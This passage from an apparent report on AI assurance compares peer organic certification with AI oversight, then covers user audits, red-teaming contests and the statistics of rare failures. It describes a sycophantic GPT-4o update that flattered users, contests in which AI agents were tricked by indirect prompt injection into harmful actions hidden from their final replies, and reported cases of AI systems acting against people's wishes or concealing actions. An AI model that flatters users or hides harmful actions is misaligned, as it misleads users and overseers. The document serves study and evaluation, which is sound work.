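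All eight participatory systems charged less than the cheapest accredited certificate. Their members paid a flat fee, while the certification bodies charged more for larger farms and for farms with several kinds of production. The participatory systems were cheaper partly because they did less laboratory testing. The certification bodies tested samples regularly, but several of the participatory systems did so only when someone else, such as a university, paid.

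Participatory certification also takes up members' time. The Costa Rican study followed Las Brumas, an association with 18 registered farms. In 2022 the association spent $1,453 on certification, or $85 for each of the 17 farms it inspected. A similar association nearby had paid an accredited certifier $120 per farm the year before. Las Brumas would have had to pay a similar fee on top of its existing costs, because Costa Rican law requires groups with an accredited certificate to inspect their own members too. Certification was cheap for most members of Las Brumas because a few people did most of the work. Four members put in 277 hours between them, or about 35 working days, and most of that time was unpaid. About half of those hours went on the paperwork of running a legal association, which the government requires before it will recognise a group. When the researchers put a price on time,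 certification cost these four between 13 and 216 per cent more than it cost the other members.

Peer groups and accredited certifiers both usually inspect a farm once a year. At Las Brumas, the farm tour and document check together took about 72 minutes on average. The two approaches differ during the rest of the year, when Las Brumas members had to attend a meeting every two months. In the Spanish systems, the visitors came from the same area as the farmer and included at least two producers, one of whom normally worked in the same line of farming. The accredited inspector came alone, had technical training and usually covered several areas.

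Accredited inspectors may not advise the people they inspect, which makes sense because an inspector who recommends a treatment one year would have to judge the results the next. Participatory systems encourage advice, and the Spanish groups even check whether a farmer has acted on last year's recommendations. An accredited inspection, by contrast, ends in a pass or a fail. A researcher who watched 11 inspections at Las Brumas found that most of the advice was about soil, crops and pests, and little was about the organic rules. Sometimes the farmer advised the inspectors, and on four occasions the farmer served them a meal. The advice probably improves the farming, but the advice and the meals make it harder for inspectors to write an unfavourable report.

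The participatory systems were more open about how they work. When Cuéllar-Padilla and colleagues asked private certification bodies for their procedures, only one agreed. The others said the documents were confidential, and refused even when the researchers offered to sign a confidentiality agreement. *Standardisation and guarantee systems* (Lemeilleur and Allaire, 2016) reports that Certified Naturally Grown, in the United States, publishes its inspection reports online with the inspectors' names. A farmer who overlooks fraud when inspecting a neighbour therefore risks his own reputation.

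An accredited body leaves the final decision to technical staff who did not visit the farm. The Spanish participatory systems decide collectively, and in some of them the whole membership votes. This spreads the power to exclude a farmer, but the voters may include people who know and like the farmer.

The Spanish comparison relies mainly on written rules, and practice can differ considerably from them. At Las Brumas, the president and one other farmer carried out all 17 inspections in 2022. The inspectors did not rotate, and the association had no separate procedure for making a decision after a visit. A customer used to join the inspections but had not returned since the pandemic. Cuéllar-Padilla and colleagues suggest that participatory systems have problems when outside organisations set them up for farmers who don't realise how much work they involve. They may be right, but Las Brumas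 was run entirely by its own members and still struggled to share out the work.

### Can rotation rule out fraud?

The economist Sylvaine Lemeilleur claims in *Participatory guarantee systems* (2022) that rotating inspectors and banning reciprocal inspections are "strong enough to ensure there is no possibility of fraud". The article, from CIRAD (the French centre for agricultural research in developing countries), gives no data to support this. Lemeilleur knows these systems well, but she also sits on IFOAM's committee for them. Her earlier paper with Allaire concluded more cautiously that control by neighbours "seems just as credible" as accredited certification.

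A ban on reciprocal inspections makes it harder for two members to trade leniency, as it does among accountants. Certified Naturally Grown arranges its members in a ring so that, for example, Rosa inspects Tomás, Tomás inspects Inés and Inés inspects Rosa. Rotating inspectors also makes it harder for an inspector and a farmer to build up an understanding over several years. But in a ring of three neighbours, Tomás can still complain about Rosa to Inés just before Inés visits her. And if nobody in the group wants strict inspections, rotating the inspectors makes no difference.

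Small groups may be unable to follow these rules. In New Zealand, the members of each local group all inspect one another. Lemeilleur and Allaire report that the country's certification scheme adds random audits by outsiders to guard against collusion.

The rules also don't help with violations that visitors can't see. If the signs of a forbidden spraying last for two weeks, a visit on a random day of the year has about a 4 per cent chance of falling within that period, and a farmer who knows the date in advance can easily spray at another time. Neighbours who pass the field every few days are much more likely to notice. Lemeilleur and Allaire emphasise this everyday observation and the shame of cheating people who work just as hard to follow the rules. Both probably deter fraud. But a farmer who notices something also has to be willing to report a neighbour whose help he may need next week,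 and Lemeilleur and Allaire acknowledge that mutual control can cause serious tension in a community.

To find out how much fraud gets through, someone has to check the produce independently. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture tested 571 samples of fruit and vegetables for about 200 pesticides. All the samples carried its organic seal, which depends on accredited certification. The department reported no detectable residues in 57 per cent of the samples, traces within the permitted limits in 39 per cent and violations of the rules in 4 per cent. These results are only a rough measure of cheating, because pesticide can drift over from a neighbour's field and a farmer can break other organic rules without leaving any residue.

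A similar test of peer-certified vegetables would allow at least a crude comparison, but neither the Spanish and Costa Rican studies nor Lemeilleur and Allaire's work included one. They therefore don't show whether participatory systems miss more or fewer violations than accredited certifiers. Lemeilleur and Allaire say that breaches are fairly uncommon and often involve poor record-keeping, but this describes only the breaches that groups found, and a group that missed every case of forbidden spraying would report the same thing.

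At Las Brumas, the association's own inspectors found no breaches in 2022. Government inspectors, who visit a sample of the farms every year, apparently did find some, since the association later spent time proving that it had corrected them. These may have been gaps in the paperwork rather than anything serious, but they are slight evidence that a second inspection can find things the first one missed.

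Some farms have both participatory and accredited certification, which makes it harder to credit either one for a farm's good behaviour. Some of the Spanish groups admit only farmers who already have an official certificate, and more than half of Nature & Progrès's producers held one when Lemeilleur and Allaire wrote. A larger study could avoid this problem by testing produce from farms with only a participatory certificate. Regular testing would not be a huge burden. Accredited certifiers in the United States must test samples from 5 per cent of their farms and other operations each year, according to USDA, mainly to check that they are preventing contamination. At that rate, Las Brumas would test about one farm a year.

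### From farms to AI developers

This evidence comes from farms, so any conclusion about AI developers is an inference. Participatory certification seems to work best when a group has many similar members who meet often and keep few secrets from one another, when visitors can see how a member works, and when a single missed fault does little harm. The largest AI developers fit nearly all of these conditions poorly.

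So few companies develop their own AI models that even if reviewers rotated, they would soon be reviewing one another. Small companies that adapt existing models for jobs such as answering customers' questions are far more numerous, and their products are often very similar.

Farming is also easier to observe than AI development. Rosa's visitors can look at the weeds in her field and the sacks in her shed, but visitors to Larkfield's office would mostly see people at desks. They would still need internal records to check Claim B, about the tests on every model.

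Open-weight projects do better here because they publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can download the model and test it. If a project also publishes its training data, code and test logs, its peers can repeat much of the work. But they can't tell from the weights alone which tests the developers ran before release. And a claim about how rarely a safeguard fails, like Larkfield's claim A, means little if users can run the model without the safeguard.

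Contributors to an open project may be in touch every day, more often than most farmers meet, but many have never met in person, and some use false names. A contributor who loses the others' trust can come back under another name, whereas a farmer can't easily move his farm away from neighbours who shun him. A project could reduce this problem by publishing reviewers' real names with their reports, as Certified Naturally Grown does.

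Farmers and frontier developers differ even more in how much they need to keep secret. At Las Brumas, the inspectors told farmers what had worked on other members' land, and on two visits inspectors and farmers exchanged seeds or seedlings. This sharing of knowledge is a large part of what members get in return for their unpaid time. Frontier developers have trade secrets to guard and could hardly talk so freely. Strict confidentiality would protect those secrets, but participants would lose much of the benefit that makes farmers willing to take part. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle for open-weight projects, which have already published much of what a competitor would want to know.

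Peer certification is less suited to the most capable models, open or closed, because a missed fault could do more harm. If Rosa's group overlooks a forbidden pesticide, some of her customers may eat residues, and the group can suspend her when it finds out. Reminders, warnings and suspensions work when people can usually correct their mistakes, but they would come too late if a model had already helped somebody make a biological weapon. Open weights make this worse because a developer can't recall downloaded copies. A highly capable open-weight model could therefore be ideal for peers to inspect and still be too dangerous to approve on their word alone.

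The best candidates for this kind of certification are probably small developers with similar products and limited potential for harm. For example, 20 companies that sell appointment-booking chatbots to dentists in different cities could agree on a shared set of tests and a rule for reporting incidents. Each year, staff from two of the other companies and someone from a dental practice could visit each member, repeat some of the tests, read the complaints and report to the whole group. Nature & Progrès expects each producer to spend about two and a half days a year preparing for and hosting a visit, inspecting someone else's farm and attending a committee meeting. At the same rate, the 20 companies would spend a total of 50 days a year, though checking software could easily take longer than inspecting a farm.

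The dental group would have weaknesses too. If all 20 chatbots ran on Larkfield's model, the companies might share the same blind spots, and none of them could inspect how Larkfield had trained it, so they would still need somebody else to check the model. A few enthusiasts might also do most of the inspections, as happened at Las Brumas, so the group would do well to pay its inspectors. And if a regulator forced unwilling companies to join, they might carry out the visits and complete the paperwork without the commitment that participatory systems depend on.

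Larkfield could still borrow some of the farmers' practices without relying on its competitors for approval. It could agree with its auditor in advance on the consequences of each kind of breach, and publish the list. The auditor could also start each new audit with last year's recommendations and report which ones the company had carried out.

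## What users find when they test AI systems

People who use an AI system see only the finished product, but there may be millions of them, they use it in ways its developer never thought of, and nobody has to appoint them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour in software they were using and looked into it. It also describes a company that spent many months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning program, and learned only after release that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

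### From an odd photo to a changed product

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a wide screenshot of himself and a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's software automatically cropped wide pictures for previews, and it cropped this one to show only the user. He had been posting about a similar fault in the video-calling program Zoom, so he was probably alert to this one.

He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again. The preview still showed him, so the software wasn't just choosing one side. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell in both arrangements. Somebody suggested that the software might be selecting for McConnell's red tie, so users swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Others tried different backgrounds, levels of contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. Thousands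 of users took part, and newspapers reported the story. Twitter, which had said that it tested the software for bias before using it, promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to give users more control.

Shen and colleagues divide such cases into four stages: someone notices a fault, they tell others, the group forms and tests explanations, and ideally the company fixes the fault. Many cases stop early. In January 2019, for example, another user had pointed out that the same software cropped out the heads of two women in a picture but not those of the two men beside them. Few people joined in, and the report had little effect.

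Publicity for users' claims does not depend on proof. Small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to advertise. They never proved it, but the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, all unsuccessful, and a lot of press coverage. By contrast, users of Booking.com showed that a hotel with the worst possible marks in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. Hardly anyone outside the site noticed, although the company eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

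A chatbot's faults are harder to confirm, because it may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a nurse notices that Larkfield's chatbot, asked in Tagalog, has approved a dangerous dose of a painkiller. She opens a new conversation, in case her earlier messages influenced the answer, and asks ten times in Tagalog and ten times in English. The chatbot approves the dose three times in Tagalog and never in English. If language made no difference, all three failures would still fall in Tagalog by chance about one time in ten, so she needs more evidence. She posts the exact wording, the date and the model's name, and 30 colleagues repeat the test. One notices that the Tagalog question used a local brand name, puts that name into the English question and gets the same bad answer. The nurse was wrong to blame the language, but Larkfield's engineers now know to investigate the brand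 name.

### Experiments with untrained testers

In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining a widely used program that scores online comments for toxicity. Each participant rated a small sample of comments, and the tool used other people's ratings to predict how that participant would rate many thousands more. It then showed the topics where these predictions differed most from the program's scores. The participants rediscovered faults that experts had already reported. They also found some that had received little attention, such as missing hatred in veiled language and flagging slurs that minority groups had reclaimed.

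*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study, in which 45 students at one American university spent 40 minutes looking for harmful results from Stable Diffusion, an open-source program that makes images from written prompts. They could put the results of two prompts side by side, browse examples from expert audits and see what other students had reported. They used a form to report what they had seen, who it might harm and why, and what a better result would look like.

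Participants submitted 164 reports, and 74 per cent of these compared two prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living reviewed the reports, and all ten found things they could act on. This is encouraging, but it is only their opinion of the reports' usefulness, and the study didn't track whether any report led to a repair. The researchers and a separate group of checkers also found dozens of the reports hard to interpret.

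The examples helped students get started, and students who looked at more of them reported more problems per prompt. But many of their reports were close variations on the examples they had just seen. Of the 205 labels students used for affected groups, 37 per cent were for race and 32 per cent for gender. A company that received all 164 reports could still know very little about how the program depicts old age or poverty.

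Untrained testers often find nothing. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students, most of them new to this work, to find faults in an AI shopping assistant. Each had 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with help from other AI programs, which suggested questions, pointed out possible failures and drafted the report. The students judged 11 of their 248 attempts successful when working alone and 51 of 310 when they had help, and the average student's success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. However, 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either session.

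It isn't clear how much of the rise came from better searching. The students decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and when they had help, they saw the AI's opinion first. With help, they rated 43 per cent of the exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14 per cent when they worked alone. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which students had help. Until someone does that, companies should not assume that polished reports from AI-assisted users reflect the users' own thinking.

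### Users compared with experts

Few studies compare what users and experts find in the same system. One of the most useful, *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), uses more than 17,000 messages to compare how teachers tested the educational chatbots they had built with how people later used them. The teachers' tests covered 91 per cent of the ordinary uses but only 26 per cent of the adversarial ones, such as getting the chatbot to ghostwrite an assignment. In 92 per cent of the cases where a chatbot simply handed over an answer, its instructions already forbade this. The teachers had written the rule but hadn't tried to break it, probably because they pictured a cooperative student. A professional tester would have been more suspicious, so these figures are better evidence about people who build a system than about experts in attacking one.

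Singapore's regulator has come closer to a direct comparison. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes two rounds of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. In the first, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology looked for cultural bias in four language models. Trained judges accepted 1,335 of the experts' 2,209 reports (60 per cent). In the second, a wider group of 308 people took part online over 12 days, and the judges accepted 1,887 of the group's 3,104 reports (61 per cent).

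The similar percentages suggest that the wider group was not much more prone to false alarms. But the experts were more productive, with about 25 accepted reports each in half a day, compared with about six for each online participant. This was not a controlled experiment, because the two groups worked under different conditions and the experts had helped define which biases counted. The totals also don't show whether the groups found the same faults.

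Expert testers have gaps in their knowledge too. None of the 22 red-teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked on red-teaming with a specialist from outside computer science. A chemist or a nurse who uses a chatbot every day may recognise a bad answer that such a team would accept.

But users can report only what they notice. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) distinguishes failures that users react to from those they miss, and a user who misses one may even thank the chatbot for a wrong answer. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), less skilled users tend to accept the answers they get, while skilled users run into more failures, partly because they work with the AI in ways that expose its mistakes. A product for beginners could therefore fail often and draw few complaints.

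### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Four days after it began withdrawing the update, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of how the sycophancy reached users.

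OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally gone well, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

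The release was complete on Friday 25 April. Over the next two days OpenAI watched how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it knew there was a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for about three days before the withdrawal began. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals that alerted it, but gives no number of complaints and doesn't say which signal came first, so user feedback may be only part of the reason it found the problem.

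Users had also helped to cause the fault. For this update, OpenAI used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users as an additional reward in training. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can reward sycophancy because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Someone may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls his business plan brilliant, but be appalled to see the model say the same to a stranger who is about to quit her job. Companies therefore learn different things from asking users which answers they like and asking them what is wrong with those answers.

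OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes offer an early version to users who want to comment on it. Early access would let users comment before release, when they normally can't see the model. But the small trial of GPT-4o had already given users early access, and it made the company more confident in a bad update. Early access is likely to help only if the company asks users to look for faults and is willing to delay the release when they find some.

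### Testing for points and prizes

Some companies pay the public to look for flaws in their systems. In 2021 Twitter offered a bounty for evidence of bias in its cropping software, which users had examined without pay the year before. Competitions now attract far more attempts than volunteers could organise. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people tried to trick AI agents into harmful actions. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least sometimes, with failure rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan (2025), the company that hosted both contests, reports that a bigger one in spring 2025 drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of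 which 62,000 succeeded.

The contestants succeeded in about 3 per cent of attempts in both contests, but that figure depends on what counts as an attempt. In the smaller contest, they could practise before submitting an attempt for judging. They submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, and about 13 per cent of those succeeded. They also knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker normally would, and a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately. So the percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use.

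In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no hint of what it had done. An ordinary user who read that reply would have had nothing to report. Even a large number of attentive users cannot replace testers who try to cause such failures and know where to look for the evidence.

Paid testers also focus on what the scoring rewards. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that the 2025 contest awarded its $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successes, speed and being first. In Singapore's first round, a biased answer earned three points if the tester got it with one prompt and only one point if it took three. Single prompts produced 86 per cent of the accepted reports. IMDA had good reason for the rule, since it wanted short examples for building automatic tests. But long conversations earned nothing extra, so we can't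 tell from the 86 per cent whether bias usually appears in the first answer or after a long conversation.

The wording of red-teaming instructions can also affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and automated methods, then wrote 45 versions of the instructions and had an AI attacker follow each of them, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included a definition of harm. People may not respond to wording as an AI does, but publishing the instructions with the results, as the paper proposes, takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

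Spontaneous reports come from real use, and no organiser has told people where to look, but nobody counts the times when nothing went wrong. If a thousand people post screenshots of Larkfield's filter failing, the failures might come from a million harmful requests or from a hundred million. Only the higher failure rate, a thousand in a million, would contradict Larkfield's claim A, that the filter fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. A contest records every attempt, so it produces a failure rate, but only for the requests that contestants chose to make.

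### What users can't reach

Twitter's users could show how the software cropped a picture, but they could not find out whether the company had really tested it for bias. Larkfield's customers likewise cannot check claim B, that every model passed the tests in the company's framework.

They can still give an auditor somewhere to start. If users show that the chatbot approves a dangerous dose, the auditor can ask for the test that should have caught this and see whether anybody ran it. None of the experiments described here checked a user's report against a company's records, so this idea is sensible but untested. Users are better placed to check claim C, that Larkfield reported every serious incident within 72 hours. A customer can disprove it with a dated record of a serious incident that Larkfield already knew about but reported three weeks later.

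### Disagreements about harm

Honest users can disagree about whether the same output is a problem. Kingsley and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, showed 2,197 people image search results, some of which earlier research had identified as biased. People from marginalised gender or sexual-orientation groups tended to rate the examples as more harmful, but the researchers found no similar pattern for people from marginalised racial groups. Ratings also varied with whether people had experienced discrimination and whether they had friends or relatives in a marginalised group. The make-up of a panel can therefore change its verdict, and the organiser can't predict how from a few demographic labels.

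Some disputes have no clear answer. In Singapore's challenge, a model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a Bihari man who was looking for a partner. A tester flagged this as a failure to include other regions. IMDA thought it might be unfair to penalise the model, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Experts also disagree. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers wrote 24 scenarios in which AI went wrong and asked four specialists to diagnose each one. In three scenarios, at least two specialists rejected the researchers' explanation.

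Deng and colleagues tried one remedy, which is to have other people check each report. They recruited 84 people online, and on average 80 per cent of the checkers said they could understand why the student found the image harmful. When they couldn't, the usual reason was unclear writing. But in a few cases every member of the research team understood the harm and most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from students whose group had few members among the checkers. A simple majority vote would have thrown out these reports, even though they described the harms a company was least likely to think of by itself.

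A better rule would be to publish the split and keep the minority reports for closer review. WeAudit's form also let students mark a problem as relevant to their own identity, and one industry evaluator said their team would give such reports more weight. Nobody has yet tested whether either practice leads to better decisions. Singapore instead trained its judges with a written guide to what counted as harmful. That should make verdicts more consistent, but whoever writes the guide settles many of the disagreements in advance.

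### Who takes part, and on whose behalf

People who complain about an AI product may not be typical of its users. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected failures from Reddit posts and found that some communities mentioned them more often than others. Those communities may encounter more failures, or they may only complain more. The two experiments with image generators and shopping assistants relied on university students, who are younger than most customers.

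Organisers can recruit more widely, and some evidence suggests that this works. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and objected that these mostly showed disabled people as sad, lonely wheelchair users. In Singapore's first round, prompts in regional languages produced 69 per cent of the accepted reports. An English-only exercise would have missed these, although the testers' own fluency may explain part of that figure. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the challenge has since grown to 14 Asian countries, with more than 80 participants looking for leaks of private data.

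Getting people to test a wide range of topics is harder than getting them to take part. WeAudit showed 45 students which topics the others had neglected, and 12 said this had nudged them towards one, but more than two-thirds of the labels were still about race or gender. Extra pay for neglected topics might work better. Singapore gave bonus points for covering more kinds of bias, but it had no comparison group without the bonus.

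A rival could also pay 200 people to attack Larkfield's chatbot for a month and publish the 50 worst answers. All 50 could be genuine and still give a false impression, because the rival's own chatbot might have done just as badly under the same pressure. Organisers should therefore disclose who paid, publish the number of attempts as well as the failures, and let somebody neutral repeat a sample. Contests also hide the models' names from participants, which makes it harder to single out one company. Dziemian and colleagues did this to keep preconceptions from affecting people's choice of model, but did not measure whether it would stop a determined competitor, who might recognise a model by its style. The best protection is a fault that anyone can reproduce, such as McConnell appearing in the preview regardless of why the tester swapped the ties.

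### Permission to test

Developers' terms of use often forbid trying to get round a model's safeguards, but a well-meaning tester may have to do so. The company can close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. Large organisations can also lose access, as OpenAI did when Anthropic cut it off in a dispute over terms.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for testing. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more in practice, since closing an account ends the work at once and costs the company nothing.

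American law only partly protects people who test AI systems. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking statute. Companies can still sue testers or close their accounts. The policy also concerns security flaws, so someone who checks a chatbot for racial bias can't safely assume it applies.

Criminals might claim to be testers too, so a promise can depend on what people do rather than on what they say about themselves. To be covered, they must use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone, stop once they have demonstrated the fault, and report anything dangerous privately first. Software companies have run bug bounties on similar terms for years. It remains untested whether such promises would bring AI developers more or better reports.

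Contests avoid the legal problem because the organisers arrange access to the models in advance. But developers then decide which models and questions are open to testing. Researchers who obey the terms face the same limit, and a developer with something to hide has a reason to refuse permission.

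## How many tests or users it takes to find a rare failure

Larkfield's claim A, that its filter fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, is about a rate, so a check can support it only by covering enough requests. Suppose the filter fails on a share p of harmful requests. It then has a 1 − p chance of handling a random one correctly. If the requests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, the filter handles two in a row correctly with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, the chance of at least one six in four rolls of a die is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 per cent.

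The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after a tester tries n requests and sees no failure. The usual estimate is the rate p at which n requests would produce no failures only 5 per cent of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can rule out only a risk above about 1 in 100.

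To support claim A, a tester would need about 30,000 random harmful requests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight widely used test sets. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and a popular one has 520. A filter that failed on one request in 1,000, ten times Larkfield's limit, would have a 59 per cent chance of handling 520 random requests without a failure.

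### Finding a fault and showing its absence

No number of clean tests can prove that the filter never fails, though one failure would disprove it. Claim A is harder to disprove because it allows some failures. If the filter failed on 1 in 10,000 requests, a test of 3,000 requests would find at least one failure about 26 per cent of the time, so one failure is weak evidence against Larkfield's claim. The test would find two or more only about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a filter that failed on 1 in 1,000. A test of 3,000 requests will therefore usually expose a filter ten times worse than claimed, but supporting the claim takes 30,000 requests without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test allows one failure.

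A clean result is still strong evidence when the suspected failure is common. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100 with one that does so half as often. In 520 prompts, the first should give about five harmful answers and the second between two and three, so a clean result strongly favours the safer model. Even a result with one harmful answer favours the safer model. If the rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the models would produce clean results 95 and 97 per cent of the time respectively, so a clean result would hardly distinguish them.

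### One failure in a million conversations

Suppose Larkfield's chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a medicine in one conversation in a million. An expert who reads 5,000 random conversations has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing it, and would have to read three million for a 95 per cent chance. But if she knows that chatbots confuse local brand names and asks about those, the failure might be a thousand times more likely in each test. She would then have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding it in 5,000 tests.

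Larkfield's users have 100 million conversations, so the failure happens in about 100 conversations. If users notice and report 1 per cent of failures, the company will get one report on average, and the chance of getting at least one is about 63 per cent.

| Who looks | Conversations | Failures seen or reported, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, random sample | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
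| Expert, targeted tests | 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Users who report 1% of failures | 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| Users who report 0.01% of failures | 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

The expert's advantage depends on an assumed thousandfold gain from targeting. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured a smaller gain from a different technique. They put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked once, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many repetitions, they altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe and collected harmful answers from the altered version. They then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This produced similar estimates with 10 to 20 times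 fewer samples.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so ordinary users can't apply it. But it gives a failure rate for the original model, whereas the expert's brand-name questions show only that the failure exists. To estimate how often it happens in ordinary use, she would also need to know how often people ask such questions.

Testers can also try to forecast failures they haven't seen. Some questions are far riskier than others, so each has its own probability of failure, and the chance of at least one failure in n questions is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated these probabilities and extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions in a test to larger numbers of questions. When 900 questions were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor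 of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough for an early warning but too rough to settle claim A, since the true rate could easily be 1 in 2,000 when the forecast is 1 in 20,000. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask later.

### When nobody complains

A conversation leads to a genuine report only if the chatbot fails and somebody notices and reports the failure. The chance of this is the failure rate, p, multiplied by the reporting rate, r. If N conversations produce no reports, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/N on p × r, and therefore about 3/(N × r) on p.

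With 100 million conversations and a reporting rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 3 in a million, or up to 300 failures. With a reporting rate of 0.01 per cent, it is 3 in 10,000, or up to 30,000 failures. Larkfield knows how many conversations there were but probably doesn't know which reporting rate is closer to the truth.

Medicine has better data, because researchers can monitor a group of patients closely, count the harmful drug reactions and see how many reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 such studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported, with the middle half of the studies between 82 and 98 per cent. If Larkfield's users reported failures at the median rate of 6 per cent, having no reports would put an upper limit of 1 in 2 million on the failure rate.

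However, reporting rates vary too much to apply one to another setting with confidence. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the Canadian reporting programme received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6 per cent of severe skin reactions among 81 patients. Chatbot users may report less reliably than doctors, who have medical training and an established place to send reports.

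For AI products, the nearest figures to a reporting rate come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an AI coding assistant. The developers rated about 0.6 per cent of turns and used the buttons at least once in 2 per cent of conversations. Users of an earlier research chatbot did so in 19 per cent of conversations, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). None of these figures is a reporting rate, because the ratings include praise and nobody counted the bad answers.

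The Google data do give a rough upper limit on how often the developers complained when they were displeased. An AI classifier found signs of displeasure in about 7 per cent of the turns, or roughly 2,500, but the developers left only about 200 ratings. Even if every rating was a complaint about one of those turns, they complained about at most 8 per cent of them.

Public databases can't supply the missing figure either. The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found 698 incidents in five months, on the social network X alone, in which AI systems appeared to act against people's wishes or hide what they were doing. The two counts use different definitions, but the gap suggests that the database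 misses many incidents. One of its editors told TIME that news coverage captures only a fraction of what people experience. Companies could add cases from their own records, but documenting harm exposes them to lawsuits, according to the AI Incident Database.

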